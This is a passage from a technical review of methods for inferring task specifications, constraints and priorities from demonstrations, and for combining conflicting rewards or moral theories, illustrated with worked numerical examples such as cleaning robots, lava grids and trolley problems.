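| Score for "avoid lava" | 0.46 nats | 2.51 nats |

A demonstration that satisfies both rules favours "charge" in the short episode and "avoid lava" in the long one, even if the demonstrator's priorities are the same in both.

Strictly speaking, the specification has changed too, because it is a set of traces of one fixed length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that a phrase such as "avoid lava" describes a different set of traces when the world or its dynamics change. In his thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte therefore defines an "abstract" specification over observed features such as tile colours. This specification keeps its meaning in a new building if the robot recognises the same features there.

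Because the rule means the same thing in both environments, a learner can still combine their demonstrations by adding up each candidate's scores. With one demonstration from each environment, "charge" scores 0.89 nats and "avoid lava" scores 2.98, so the evidence favours "avoid lava" by about eight to one. This comparison is fair because both candidates are scored on the same two demonstrations. It would be unfair to compare the 0.86 for "charge" in one environment with the 2.51 for "avoid lava" in the other.

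### Guessing the demonstrator's success rate

A learner needs many demonstrations to estimate p reliably, and otherwise has to assume a value. If nine out of ten demonstrations succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from about 56 to 99.7 per cent. For a task with q = 0.1, λ could then be anywhere from 2.4 to 8.2.

With two demonstrations, the assumed p can determine which specification is inferred. Suppose random actions satisfy a strict candidate 1 per cent of the time and a lenient one 20 per cent of the time. Both demonstrations satisfy the lenient candidate, but only one satisfies the strict candidate.

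| Assumed p | Odds, strict to lenient |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.8 | about even |
| 0.9 | 1 to 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 1 to 24.5 |

A learner that is set to allow for mistakes can treat the failed demonstration as a mistake, but one set to assume near-perfect demonstrations has to prefer the rule that both demonstrations satisfy. If both demonstrations satisfied both candidate rules, p would cancel out and its value would not matter.

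Fixing p means assuming that people do equally well at all tasks, whereas fixing λ means assuming that they do worse at harder ones. Under the simple formula, a demonstrator with a λ of 10 succeeds 96 per cent of the time when q is 0.001 but only 18 per cent of the time when q is 0.00001.

Still, p is much easier to defend than the scale of a reward. A success rate means the same thing for every task, and someone who knows the task can check it by marking a few demonstrations as successes or failures. A learner can also average over plausible values of p. If it gives equal weight to every p between 0.5 and 1, the odds in the example are 1.15 to 1 in favour of the strict candidate, which is reasonable when the two demonstrations support different candidates.

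### When the robot cannot keep both rules

Suppose a cleaning robot has to follow two rules, "don't injure anyone" and "clean every room", and has two plans:

| | No injury | Every room clean | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 99% | 50% | 49.5% |
| Balanced plan | 80% | 80% | 64% |

A robot that maximises its chance of satisfying both rules picks the balanced plan, which raises the risk of an injury from 1 to 20 per cent. This holds whether or not the rules are satisfied independently, because the cautious plan satisfies both at most 50 per cent of the time and the balanced plan does so at least 60 per cent of the time.

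The combined specification treats an injury, a dirty room, and an injury in a dirty room as equally bad, because each makes the trace unacceptable. If an engineer assigns a penalty to each kind of failure and adds them up, the cautious plan is better whenever the penalty for an injury is more than 1.6 times the penalty for a dirty room. Almost everyone would agree that an injury is at least that much worse, but the robot can't learn this from the two specifications.

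If the rules are incompatible, every plan satisfies both with probability 0, so maximising that probability gives the robot no reason to prefer one plan over another.

### Counting violations

One way to compare imperfect plans is to measure how badly each breaks a rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, count the steps one would have to delete from a trace to make it acceptable. Each deleted step costs 1, discounted by when it happens:

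Viol(ξ) = the smallest possible sum of γᵗ over the deleted steps t

Suppose a robot touches lava at steps 3 and 7 and γ is 0.99. Deleting those two steps leaves a trace that avoids lava, at a cost of 0.97 + 0.93 = 1.90. If the rule is "charge at some point" and the robot never can, no deletion makes the trace satisfy the rule. The program then assigns the maximum cost, 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which is also the cost of touching lava at every step forever. The two costs are equal because of the counting method, not because anyone has judged the failures to be equally bad.

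Kasenberg and Scheutz use a violation cost to infer specifications. A good candidate has a low cost for the demonstrations and a high one for random behaviour, so the learner subtracts the cost for random behaviour from the cost for the demonstrations and searches for a low result. It also searches for short formulas, but Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the system's designers to decide how much extra length a better explanation justifies.

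In the first test, an agent could either try to reach a good state, with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, or not try. The agent always tried in the three demonstrations, and nearly every attempt failed. When the learner used only the outcomes, it found the intended rule, "always be in the good state", in two of 20 runs. In the other 18, it returned a rule that nothing can satisfy, which had the same score as the intended rule. When it also used the actions, it found the intended rule in all 20.

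The second test involved a vacuum cleaner with a limited battery. The learner never recovered the intended rule, "always keep vacuuming until the room is clean", but in every run it found the shorter "the room is always clean", which leads to the same behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that ordinary IRL could probably have recovered suitable rewards in both tests, and faster.

Counting steps is not enough when a robot has several rules, because a step with a dirty floor would count as much as a step in which someone gets hurt. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) therefore gives each rule a weight, which the robot pays for every step in which it suspends the rule. The weights are 1 for keeping rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people who are talking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for preventing injuries. With γ at 0.99, the robot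 faces these costs:

| Situation | Alternative | Cost of alternative | Cost of vacuuming at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle that would damage the robot | Wait three steps for it to evaporate | 2.97 | 200 |
| Broken glass, with a person who may walk in | Leave it for one step | at least 5,001 | 200 |
| Broken glass, with a person on the phone whom the robot can warn | Warn the person and leave the glass | 103.96 | 200 |

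The robot waits for the puddle to dry in the first case, vacuums the glass despite the damage in the second, and interrupts the phone call in the third. These decisions are sensible, but they depend on numbers the researchers chose by hand.

The last one also depends on the discount factor. Leaving the glass on the floor forever carries a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995. At γ = 0.995, the total penalty for warning the person is about 204, so the robot damages itself instead. Halving the length of a time step has nearly the same effect, because the floor is dirty for twice as many steps. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their method needs weights in advance and call the discounting of future violations debatable.

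Later research on conflicting rules still relies on judgements of importance. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) looks for a compatible set of norms that keeps the most important and relevant ones, so someone has to say which those are. An engineer may be able to give a strict order of priority instead of weights, or write the exception into the specification, for example "clean up glass unless you can warn everyone nearby", but either way the engineer has settled the trade-off in advance.

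Specifications do have the advantage of making conflicts visible. If the best plan satisfies all the rules together only 64 per cent of the time, the planner can report this and request guidance. A high total of summed rewards can hide a serious violation that other rewards have outweighed.

### Several specifications that fit

A learner may also be unsure which specification the demonstrator had in mind. Shah and colleagues' method, Bayesian specification inference, gives each candidate a probability. Each candidate joins three kinds of clause with "and": conditions that must always hold, subtasks the agent must complete, and orders in which it must complete them.

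Instead of calculating p or q, Shah and colleagues treat all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false clauses in an n-clause formula as equally likely. Each demonstration that satisfies the formula then multiplies the formula's odds by 2ⁿ. In effect, q is 2⁻ⁿ, as if random behaviour had an even chance of satisfying each clause. They also set the penalty for a failed demonstration by hand, so that one failure cancels out four successes.

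They tested the method on a simulated agent that visits several places while avoiding threats, and on demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. In both, the inferred formulas were more than 90 per cent similar to the true ones. In a version of the simulation with five places, three of which the agent had to visit in a fixed order, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable. A simpler likelihood that ignored the number of clauses did worse, because it favoured uninformative formulas that every demonstration satisfied.

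Here each clause counts as one unit of evidence, so the evidence for a rule depends on how engineers divide up the task. If they replace "avoid lava" with one clause for the north half of the grid and another for the south half, the meaning stays the same, but each satisfying demonstration doubles the rule's odds one extra time. After ten demonstrations, the odds are 1,024 times higher than they would have been with a single clause. The similarity measure also counts clauses. It divides the number that two formulas share by the number that appear in either, so a formula that reproduces nine of ten clauses is 90 per cent similar to the truth, whether the missing clause concerns a fork or a collision.

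These weaknesses come from a convenient approximation, and calculating q from a model of the environment would avoid the first. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It reports that the method's assessments of simulated combat exercises agreed well with those of an expert acting as mission commander.

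### Acting on an uncertain specification

Uncertainty about the task does no harm when one plan satisfies every candidate specification. Suppose a robot believes with probability 0.7 that it should put a bowl on the table and leave the fork alone, and with probability 0.3 that it should also put down a plate before the bowl. It satisfies both specifications if it places the plate, then the bowl, and never touches the fork. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses this example to show how a planner should act on such a belief.

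The candidates can also contradict each other. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, consider three of them. In simplified form, the robot believes that it should

- visit C, with probability 0.8
- visit A and never C, with probability 0.15
- visit B and never C, with probability 0.05

They propose four criteria, all of which count a satisfied candidate as +1 and a failed one as −1:

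| Criterion | What the robot maximises | Score for visiting C | Score for visiting A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | The score of the most probable candidate | 1 | −1 |
| Maximum coverage | The sum of the scores of all candidates | −1 | 1 |
| Minimum regret | The sum weighted by probability | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Chance-constrained, allowing a 10 per cent risk | The weighted sum over the most probable candidates, until their probabilities reach 90 per cent | 0.65 | −0.65 |

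Maximum coverage sends the robot to A and B, although the probability that it should go to C is 80 per cent. The criterion counts every candidate equally, so it has the same weakness as the normalisations that change when someone lists an option twice. If the learner merged the last two candidates into "visit A and B, never C", the count would be tied. Shah and colleagues recommend this criterion when each candidate comes from a different expert, where counting them equally makes more sense.

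They recommend minimum regret for specifications inferred from demonstrations. Splitting a candidate into two identical copies does not affect this criterion, because the copies share its probability. But the criterion assumes that failing the true specification is equally bad whichever candidate it is. Suppose a robot is 95 per cent sure that a guest wants nuts on the salad and 5 per cent sure that the guest is allergic to them. Under minimum regret, the robot adds the nuts. But it should leave them off if wrongly serving them is more than 19 times as bad as wrongly leaving them off. To make that comparison, the robot needs a common scale for how bad the two mistakes are, which the probabilities do not provide.

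The most-likely criterion avoids this comparison by using only the most likely candidate, which is even riskier for the allergic guest. The chance-constrained criterion ignores improbable candidates up to a limit an engineer sets. With a limit of 10 per cent, it would ignore the allergy.

Shah and colleagues tested their criteria on the dinner table, where a robot had to place eight objects and could do so in 6,720 valid orders. They used a belief learned from 30 demonstrations, which contained 25 candidates. The true specification was only the fourth most probable. For each criterion, they ran 20,000 simulated trials:

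| Criterion | Candidates used | Trials that broke a rule | Different orders tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, 10 per cent | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, 30 per cent | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable candidate lacked one of the ordering rules, so a robot that relied on it failed about half the time. Taking even three candidates into account nearly eliminated the failures. This is strong evidence for considering more than one specification, but it provides little evidence about conflicts, because an unnecessary ordering rule in this task only makes the robot's behavior somewhat less varied. The robot can therefore obey rules that may not exist with little harm.

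### Tasks that come in degrees

A yes-or-no specification cannot express "run as fast as possible", but speed helps satisfy "win the race" if the agent has a chance of losing at every step. The thesis describes several such workarounds, all of which leave the specification unchanged and put the missing numbers into the model of the environment.

The simplest device ends the episode at random, with probability 1 − γ after each step. Suppose a runner can jog to the finish in 20 steps without falling, or sprint there in 12 steps with a 10 per cent risk of a fall. The chances of winning are:

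| Chance of continuing after each step | Jog | Sprint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 80% |
| 0.97 | 54% | 62% |

The runner jogs in the first case and sprints in the second, so the chance of continuing determines how much risk is worth taking to save time. A more flexible version uses a battery that loses a unit with some probability at each step. If that probability is 10 per cent, a battery with one unit has a 35 per cent chance of lasting beyond ten steps, and one with three units has a 93 per cent chance, so an agent with a fuller battery has less reason to hurry at the start.

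To make a robot keep its distance from obstacles, Vazquez-Chanlatte adds a chance of slipping. Engineers often enlarge the obstacles in the robot's map instead, but this can close off a narrow corridor that is the only way to the goal. A chance of slipping makes the corridor risky but leaves it open. If the robot walks beside lava for five steps and has a 1/32 chance of slipping into it at each one, the total risk is 15 per cent. When the chance of continuing is 0.99 at each step, a two-step detour adds only about a 2 per cent chance of stopping before the goal, so it is well worth taking. If the chance of slipping is 1 in 1,000, the total risk from the lava is 0.5 per cent and the detour is not worth taking.

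The last technique makes observations unreliable. If a robot is more likely to register a goal region when it is near the region's centre, it will aim for the middle instead of clipping the edge. The same idea can represent minor violations. If each step on lava has a 50 per cent chance of registering, a robot that touches lava once still has a 50 per cent chance of an acceptable trace, but after five steps that chance falls to about 3 per cent.

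Together, these devices set a trade-off between lava and delay. With a 0.99 chance of continuing after each step, one step on lava halves the chance of success, as do 69 steps of delay, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. A robot that maximises its chance of success will therefore cross one lava tile to save 70 steps. An engineer who chose the two probabilities has set this trade-off, perhaps without noticing.

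Whether this is a problem depends on where the probabilities come from. If the battery really fails once in a hundred steps, the trade-off between speed and risk follows from a measurable fact. But if the engineer invented the failures to make the robot hurry, the probability is just another weight. Vazquez-Chanlatte acknowledges that specifications with these devices inherit many of the problems of ordinary rewards as well as their strengths.

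### Margins in metres and seconds

Signal temporal logic describes quantities that vary over time, and it scores a trace by the margin by which it satisfies or violates a formula. For "stay more than 2 metres from people", the score is the smallest distance during the trace minus 2 metres. The trace satisfies the rule if the score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. The score for "A and B" is the smaller of the two scores, and the score for "A or B" is the larger. Shah and colleagues mention a 2016 proposal by Aksaray and others to use such scores as rewards.

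The smaller of two numbers means little if one is in metres and the other in seconds. Suppose a robot has to stay more than 2 metres from people and finish with more than 30 seconds to spare, and it has two routes:

| | Margin in distance | Margin in time | Score with metres | Score with centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 1 m | 1 s | 1 | 1 |
| Route 2 | 0.5 m | 20 s | 0.5 | 20 |

The robot ranks route 1 higher if its software measures distance in metres and route 2 higher if it uses centimetres. Both routes satisfy both rules whichever unit it uses, so the yes-or-no verdict stays the same. To rank the routes, an engineer has to decide how many seconds of spare time count as much as a metre of spare distance, for example by dividing each margin by the largest margin of its kind that could matter.

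## Constraints, priorities and voting in place of a shared scale

An engineer who cannot say how many seconds are worth a metre can try to do without an exchange rate. The engineer can turn some goals into prohibitions, put the goals in a strict order, or combine them by voting. A robot can also keep considering several conflicting rewards until it learns more.

### Inferring only what is forbidden

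In constraint inference, the learner already knows the reward and infers only the prohibitions. If people in a warehouse want to take the shortest route but all walk around an empty-looking patch of floor, something probably keeps them off it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. The constraints they infer can forbid a state, an action or a feature such as the colour red.

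They start from the noisy-choice model in a deterministic environment, where a trace has probability exp(λ·R)/Z. Forbidding something removes the traces that contain it from the sum Z and leaves the weights of the others unchanged. If the removed traces had a total probability of m, each remaining trace becomes 1/(1 − m) times as probable. N demonstrations that respect the constraint therefore become

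1 / (1 − m)ᴺ

times as probable. If even one demonstration breaks the constraint, their probability drops to 0. The best constraint is the one that rules out the most probable traces without ruling out a demonstration. Suppose that 60 per cent of the expected routes cross patch A, 10 per cent cross patch B, and ten demonstrations avoid both. Forbidding A makes the demonstrations about 9,500 times as probable, and forbidding B makes them only 2.9 times as probable.

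This is the factor p/q from specification inference with a demonstrator who never fails, but q now describes someone pursuing the known reward instead of moving at random. If nobody pursuing that reward would visit a corner anyway, a demonstrator's staying away from it is no evidence that the corner is forbidden.

The learner has to know the reward's scale, λ, as well as its shape. Suppose candidate constraint A forbids one route that is 2 units better than the demonstrated route, and candidate B forbids five routes that are as good as the demonstrated one. Relative to the demonstrated route, the forbidden routes have a total weight of exp(2λ) for A and 5 for B. The learner chooses the candidate that forbids more weight, which is A at λ = 1 (7.4 to 5) but B at λ = 0.5 (5 to 2.7). Scobee and Sastry avoid this problem by assuming that the given reward already includes λ.

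Likelihood alone leads to overfitting here, as it does in specification inference. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one elementary constraint at a time, choosing the one that rules out the most remaining probability. They stop when the next constraint would bring the predicted behaviour closer to the recorded behaviour by less than a fixed threshold. They prove that the chosen constraints rule out at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same size.

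In the first experiment, simulated agents crossed a nine-by-nine grid by the shortest permitted path. From 100 demonstrations, the learner found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and agents would rarely have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the recorded behaviour closely but inferred many constraints that did not exist.

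In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers first learned a reward from walks without the obstacle, then inferred constraints from the walks with it. The learner found the obstacle, although it did not mark every square the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three free ones.

The method needs demonstrations without violations. A single step on lava in a hundred demonstrations prevents it from inferring a constraint against lava, whereas specification inference could treat that step as a mistake. An inferred constraint also can't be traded off against reward, however large the reward. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, use the familiar example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which also keeps out an ambulance coming for an injured person.

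Constraints from different tasks can be combined without weights, as specifications can. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned constraints from a simulated four-legged robot and transferred them to a robot with a different body and reward, and to a copy of the first robot with two legs disabled. *ILCL* (2025) learned constraints in temporal logic and tested them in new, randomly generated environments.

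Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generated routes with higher reward than the demonstrated ones and inferred that these must break some constraint, but they needed a model of the dynamics. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn the dynamics near the demonstrations and use them to generate such routes, so no robot has to go anywhere dangerous to collect data. They report more accurate constraints and safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings, though only in simulation. Their main version still assumes the reward is known.

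Zhang and colleagues also use the mathematical conditions for an optimum under constraints, which include a multiplier for each constraint. The multiplier measures how much reward the demonstrator would gain if the limit were loosened by one unit. This shows how tempting a violation was rather than how bad it would have been, so the multiplier is not an exchange rate, although it looks like one. For example, the multiplier for a speed limit is higher for a driver in a hurry, even if speeding is equally dangerous for everyone.

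Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, remove the assumption that the demonstrators' rewards are known. Their constraints limit expected totals, such as the average time spent in a danger zone. If two ways of behaving both stay within the limits, so does any random mixture of them. A robot can therefore pursue a new reward safely as long as it stays within mixtures of safe demonstrations. With few demonstrations, this may exclude many other safe ways of behaving.

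### Putting goals in strict order

Under a strict priority order, the second goal matters only when the first is tied. X ranks above Y if

J₁(X) > J₁(Y), or J₁(X) = J₁(Y) and J₂(X) > J₂(Y)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals for the two goals. Such an order is also called lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way, letter by letter. Multiplying either goal's reward by 100 changes nothing, so the goals need no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, mention an argument that many moral theories that seem only to rank actions are better represented lexicographically.

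The standard objection is that a tiny gain on the first goal outweighs any loss on the second. Suppose the cleaning robot from the earlier example can also stay in its dock all day:

| Plan | No injury | Every room clean |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dock | 99.9% | 0% |
| Cautious | 99% | 50% |
| Balanced | 80% | 80% |

If safety has strict priority over cleaning, the robot never leaves the dock, even if cleaning would raise the risk of an injury by only one in a billion. The cleaning goal would affect the robot's behaviour only when options tie exactly on safety, which is rare when a planner calculates probabilities to many decimal places. Strict priority also violates one of the axioms of expected utility theory, and no weighted sum with finite weights can reproduce it for all gambles.

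Thresholds soften the priority order. If the robot counts safety as satisfied at 99 per cent and then maximises cleaning, it chooses the cautious plan, but at 80 per cent it chooses the balanced one. The threshold sets the same trade-off as a ratio of penalties would, and is easier to state because it uses the first goal's own unit. An engineer can set a maximum risk of injury without choosing a penalty for a dirty room. However, if the first goal is a learned reward of unknown scale, a threshold of 5 has no meaning until someone fixes the scale. The trade-off is also abrupt, since at a threshold of 99 per cent the robot would reject a plan with 98.9 per cent safety and every room clean in favour of the cautious plan.

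Treating small differences as ties can lead to circular choices. Suppose three plans carry injury risks of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 per cent and have a 50, 60 and 70 per cent chance, respectively, of cleaning every room. If the robot compares risk first but ignores differences below one percentage point, it prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second. But it prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by 1.6 points.

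A priority order among people can still require a shared scale. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) tested a rule that first maximizes the return of the worst-off person, then that of the second worst-off, and so on. The rule has to compare returns across people to identify who is worst off, and its results depended on the scale of each person's reward.

### Voting between moral theories

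Ecoffet and Lehman consider an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right and assigns each theory a probability, called its credence in that theory. If the agent multiplies each theory's scores by its credence in the theory and adds them up, the result depends on the theories' units.

Their experiments use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit X people. The agent can switch it to another track, where it will hit one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes:

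| | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −X |
| Deontological score | −1 | 0 |

With five people on the track and equal credences, switching totals −1 and doing nothing totals −2.5, so the agent switches. Changing the deontological score for switching from −1 to −10 leaves the deontological preferences the same, but the totals become −5.5 for switching and −2.5 for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing.

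Ecoffet and Lehman replace the sum with a vote. In Nash voting, they train a voter program for each theory. Every voter gets the same budget for an episode and uses it to vote for or against each action. The agent multiplies each voter's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each voter learns to get the best results by its own theory's scores, given how the others vote. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter could do better by changing its strategy alone. The units of the scores do not matter, because every voter has the same budget.

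The voters quickly learned to vote tactically. In episodes with only one dilemma, each voter used its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When there were two dilemmas, the voters sometimes saved their budget for the second, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

Tactical voting also eliminated compromises. In another version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, switch it to a track with two people, or do nothing. With five people on the main track, the scores are:

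| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is nearly the best option under both theories, but Nash voting almost never chose it. A utilitarian voter with 51 per cent of the credence can force the push. Compromises did appear when the voters did not know during training which theory they were facing.

Variance voting, which is variance normalisation applied to sequences of decisions, prevents tactical voting by making each theory's votes proportional to its real preferences. The agent subtracts each theory's average score from its scores, normalises the results, and weights them by credence. In the three-option example with equal credences, switching gets 0.39 and the other two options get −0.20 each. Ecoffet and Lehman derive variance voting from Nash voting by requiring each voter's votes to be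 a shifted and rescaled copy of its scores, with a cost equal to the square of each vote. For simplicity, they also assume that the votes do not affect which situations arise.

Variance voting responded to X, the number of people on the track, even with a single dilemma. It can do so because it is a broad method: it uses one normalisation for many situations, so its choices depend on the range of those situations. In the experiments, X was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10. If the original dilemma is treated as a single choice between two options, one can calculate that an agent with equal credences switches when X is above 6.2. If X had ranged from 1 to 100 during training, the agent would switch only when X was above 58.

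As with the earlier normalisations, an option that nobody wants can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" action with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10. In many cases, the agent then did nothing where it had previously switched. In the simplified calculation, the number of people needed to justify switching rises from 6.2 to 32, because the doomsday action increases the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than the spread of the deontological scores.

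By Arrow's theorem, a deterministic voting system without a dictator cannot both respect unanimity and ignore irrelevant options, so each method has to break one of the first two conditions below:

| Condition | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Never chooses an action if every theory prefers another (Pareto) | Probably breaks it | Meets it |
| Does not change its choice when someone adds an unchosen option | Probably meets it | Breaks it |
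| Gives a theory more influence when more is at stake | Only over several decisions | Meets it |
| Can choose a compromise | Only if voters do not know their opponents | Meets it |

Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting meets the Pareto condition once training has settled. Their claims about Nash voting and the first two conditions are conjectures. Picking a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, would avoid Arrow's theorem. But if the only theory that favours an action has a credence of 0.1 per cent, that action would have a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in 1,000 decisions.

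Sequential decisions create a further difficulty. In one experiment, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Standard Q-learning scores each action under a theory as if that theory alone would determine all later decisions. The agent therefore often lied to the guard and then did not push, which was no better than doing nothing under the utilitarian theory and worse under the deontological one. Calculating the scores from what the agent would actually do next solved the problem.

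These experiments illustrate the methods' properties but provide little evidence of how the methods would perform at scale. Ecoffet and Lehman used small grids and one training run per variant. Nash voting often failed to settle, and in unstable cases Ecoffet and Lehman chose by eye which stage of training to show.

Szabo and Modgil adjust credences to the circumstances, separately for each action. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either a patient or a stock of insulin, and it has little time to predict what will happen without the insulin. They therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism for only one of the two actions. They show that this can violate even unanimity. Suppose theory 1 scores actions a and b at 10 and 9, and theory 2 scores them at 2 and 1. If the credences in the two theories are 0.1 and 0.9 for a but 0.5 each for b, then the weighted score is 2.8 for a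 and 5 for b, although both theories prefer a.

Szabo and Modgil do not think this is necessarily a flaw, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. But their adjustment makes the result depend on the zero point as well as the unit. Subtracting 9 from both of theory 1's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, yet a now gets 1.9 and b gets 0.5.

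### Ranking policies instead of scoring them

Alamdari and colleagues use only each person's ranking of the possible policies. A person's score for a policy is the share of all policies that the person likes no better than that one. One of their rules, based on the Borda count used in elections, picks the policy with the highest total score. Another, max-quantile, picks the policy whose lowest score from any person is highest. They prove that there is always a policy that everyone likes at least as much as 37 per cent of all policies.

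They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Five people each cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor. In the table, a Gini index of 0 means perfect equality, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the five people's results.

| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
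| Add the rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Worst-off person first | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Adding the rewards almost ignored one of the five people. The two rules based on ranks were much fairer, but both measures rescale each person's results to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison assumes that range normalisation is the right standard of fairness. If a penalty were ten times worse for one person than for another, the inspector might be right to favour that person, but ranks would not capture that difference. Like the earlier normalisations, ranks depend on which policies are possible.

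### Keeping several rewards in play

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers two conflicting rewards learned about the same person. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. At least one method of learning her reward must have made a wrong assumption. Multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule prescribes for independent evidence, doesn't help if each method assigns almost no probability to the other's answer.

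Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a distribution over rewards. To draw one reward from it, the program

1. chooses a random proportion b between 0 and 1,
2. simulates a set of demonstrations, with a share b from an agent pursuing the first reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the second, and
3. uses maximum causal entropy IRL to find a single reward that explains the whole set.

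The behaviour under each reward in the distribution is, on average, a mixture of the two agents' behaviour. Its true value to Alice therefore lies between the values of the two original behaviours, which protects her from anything worse than both but also rules out anything better than both.

A flight-booking example shows how MIRD differs from adding rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suppose that Alice can pay $1 for a nine-hour flight, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours or $9 for one hour. One learned reward is −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and the other is −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The first favours the quickest flight and the second the cheapest. Their sum favours the five-hour flight and doesn't show that Alice's preference is uncertain. MIRD keeps both the quickest and the cheapest flight as possible preferences, so an assistant has a reason to ask her.

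However, MIRD gives almost no weight to the two flights in between. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover intermediate trade-offs when the rewards conflict on more than one feature. Under a reward that makes someone alternate between the cheapest and the quickest flight while avoiding the others, high prices and long flights have to be attractive. The mixed behaviour is plausible, but the reward is an absurd description of Alice's tastes and could mislead the assistant when the options change.

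A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents whose weight for each feature comes from either reward. One of these agents weights dollars and hours at −1 each and would choose the five-hour flight.

The tests used a simulated kitchen with irreversible steps. Flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. The robot avoided steps that would prevent it from pursuing other rewards in the distribution. In one test, the first reward gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake only, and the second gave 1 for toast only. The sensible course was to make dough and then wait. Adding the rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF led to toast least often, though they sometimes made the robot do nothing.

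In another test, the first reward gave 3 for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the robot made dough, because the highest-scoring dish under each reward needs it. With MIRD-IF, it saved the flour in case both 3s were mistakes and pasta was best. The right choice depends on how much one trusts the two rewards when they agree.

MIRD still needs a common scale. The robot decides which steps to avoid by averaging potential losses over all the rewards in the distribution, so the rewards must share a unit. They get one because MIRD fits every reward with the same rationality coefficient. The scale of the original rewards also affects how consistently the simulated agents act. For example, an agent that gets a reward of only 0.01 for a cake will act almost at random unless the coefficient is large. The evidence for MIRD comes from one tiny environment with known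 dynamics, with five random seeds per test. MIRD also requires a separate run of IRL for every reward drawn from the distribution.

The table compares the approaches.

| Approach | What one compares | What one must assume | What one cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint inference | Prohibitions, by the probability of the traces they rule out | A known reward, including its scale, and demonstrations without violations | That a violation is sometimes worthwhile |
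| Strict priority | Results on the first goal, then on the second if tied | An order of importance | That a large gain on a lower goal outweighs a tiny loss on a higher one |
| Priority with a threshold | Whether the first goal reaches the threshold, then results on the second | An order and a threshold in a meaningful unit | That doing better than the threshold is worth a sacrifice |
| Nash voting | Votes weighted by credence | Credences and equal budgets | How strong a preference is, if there is only one decision |
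| Variance voting | Scores divided by their typical spread | Credences and a distribution of situations | That one theory has more at stake overall |
| Borda and max-quantile | Each person's ranking of policies | That everyone counts equally, and a set of possible policies | How much better one policy is than another |
| MIRD | Simulated behaviour under each reward | A rationality coefficient and a distribution of mixtures | A compromise that neither reward would lead to |
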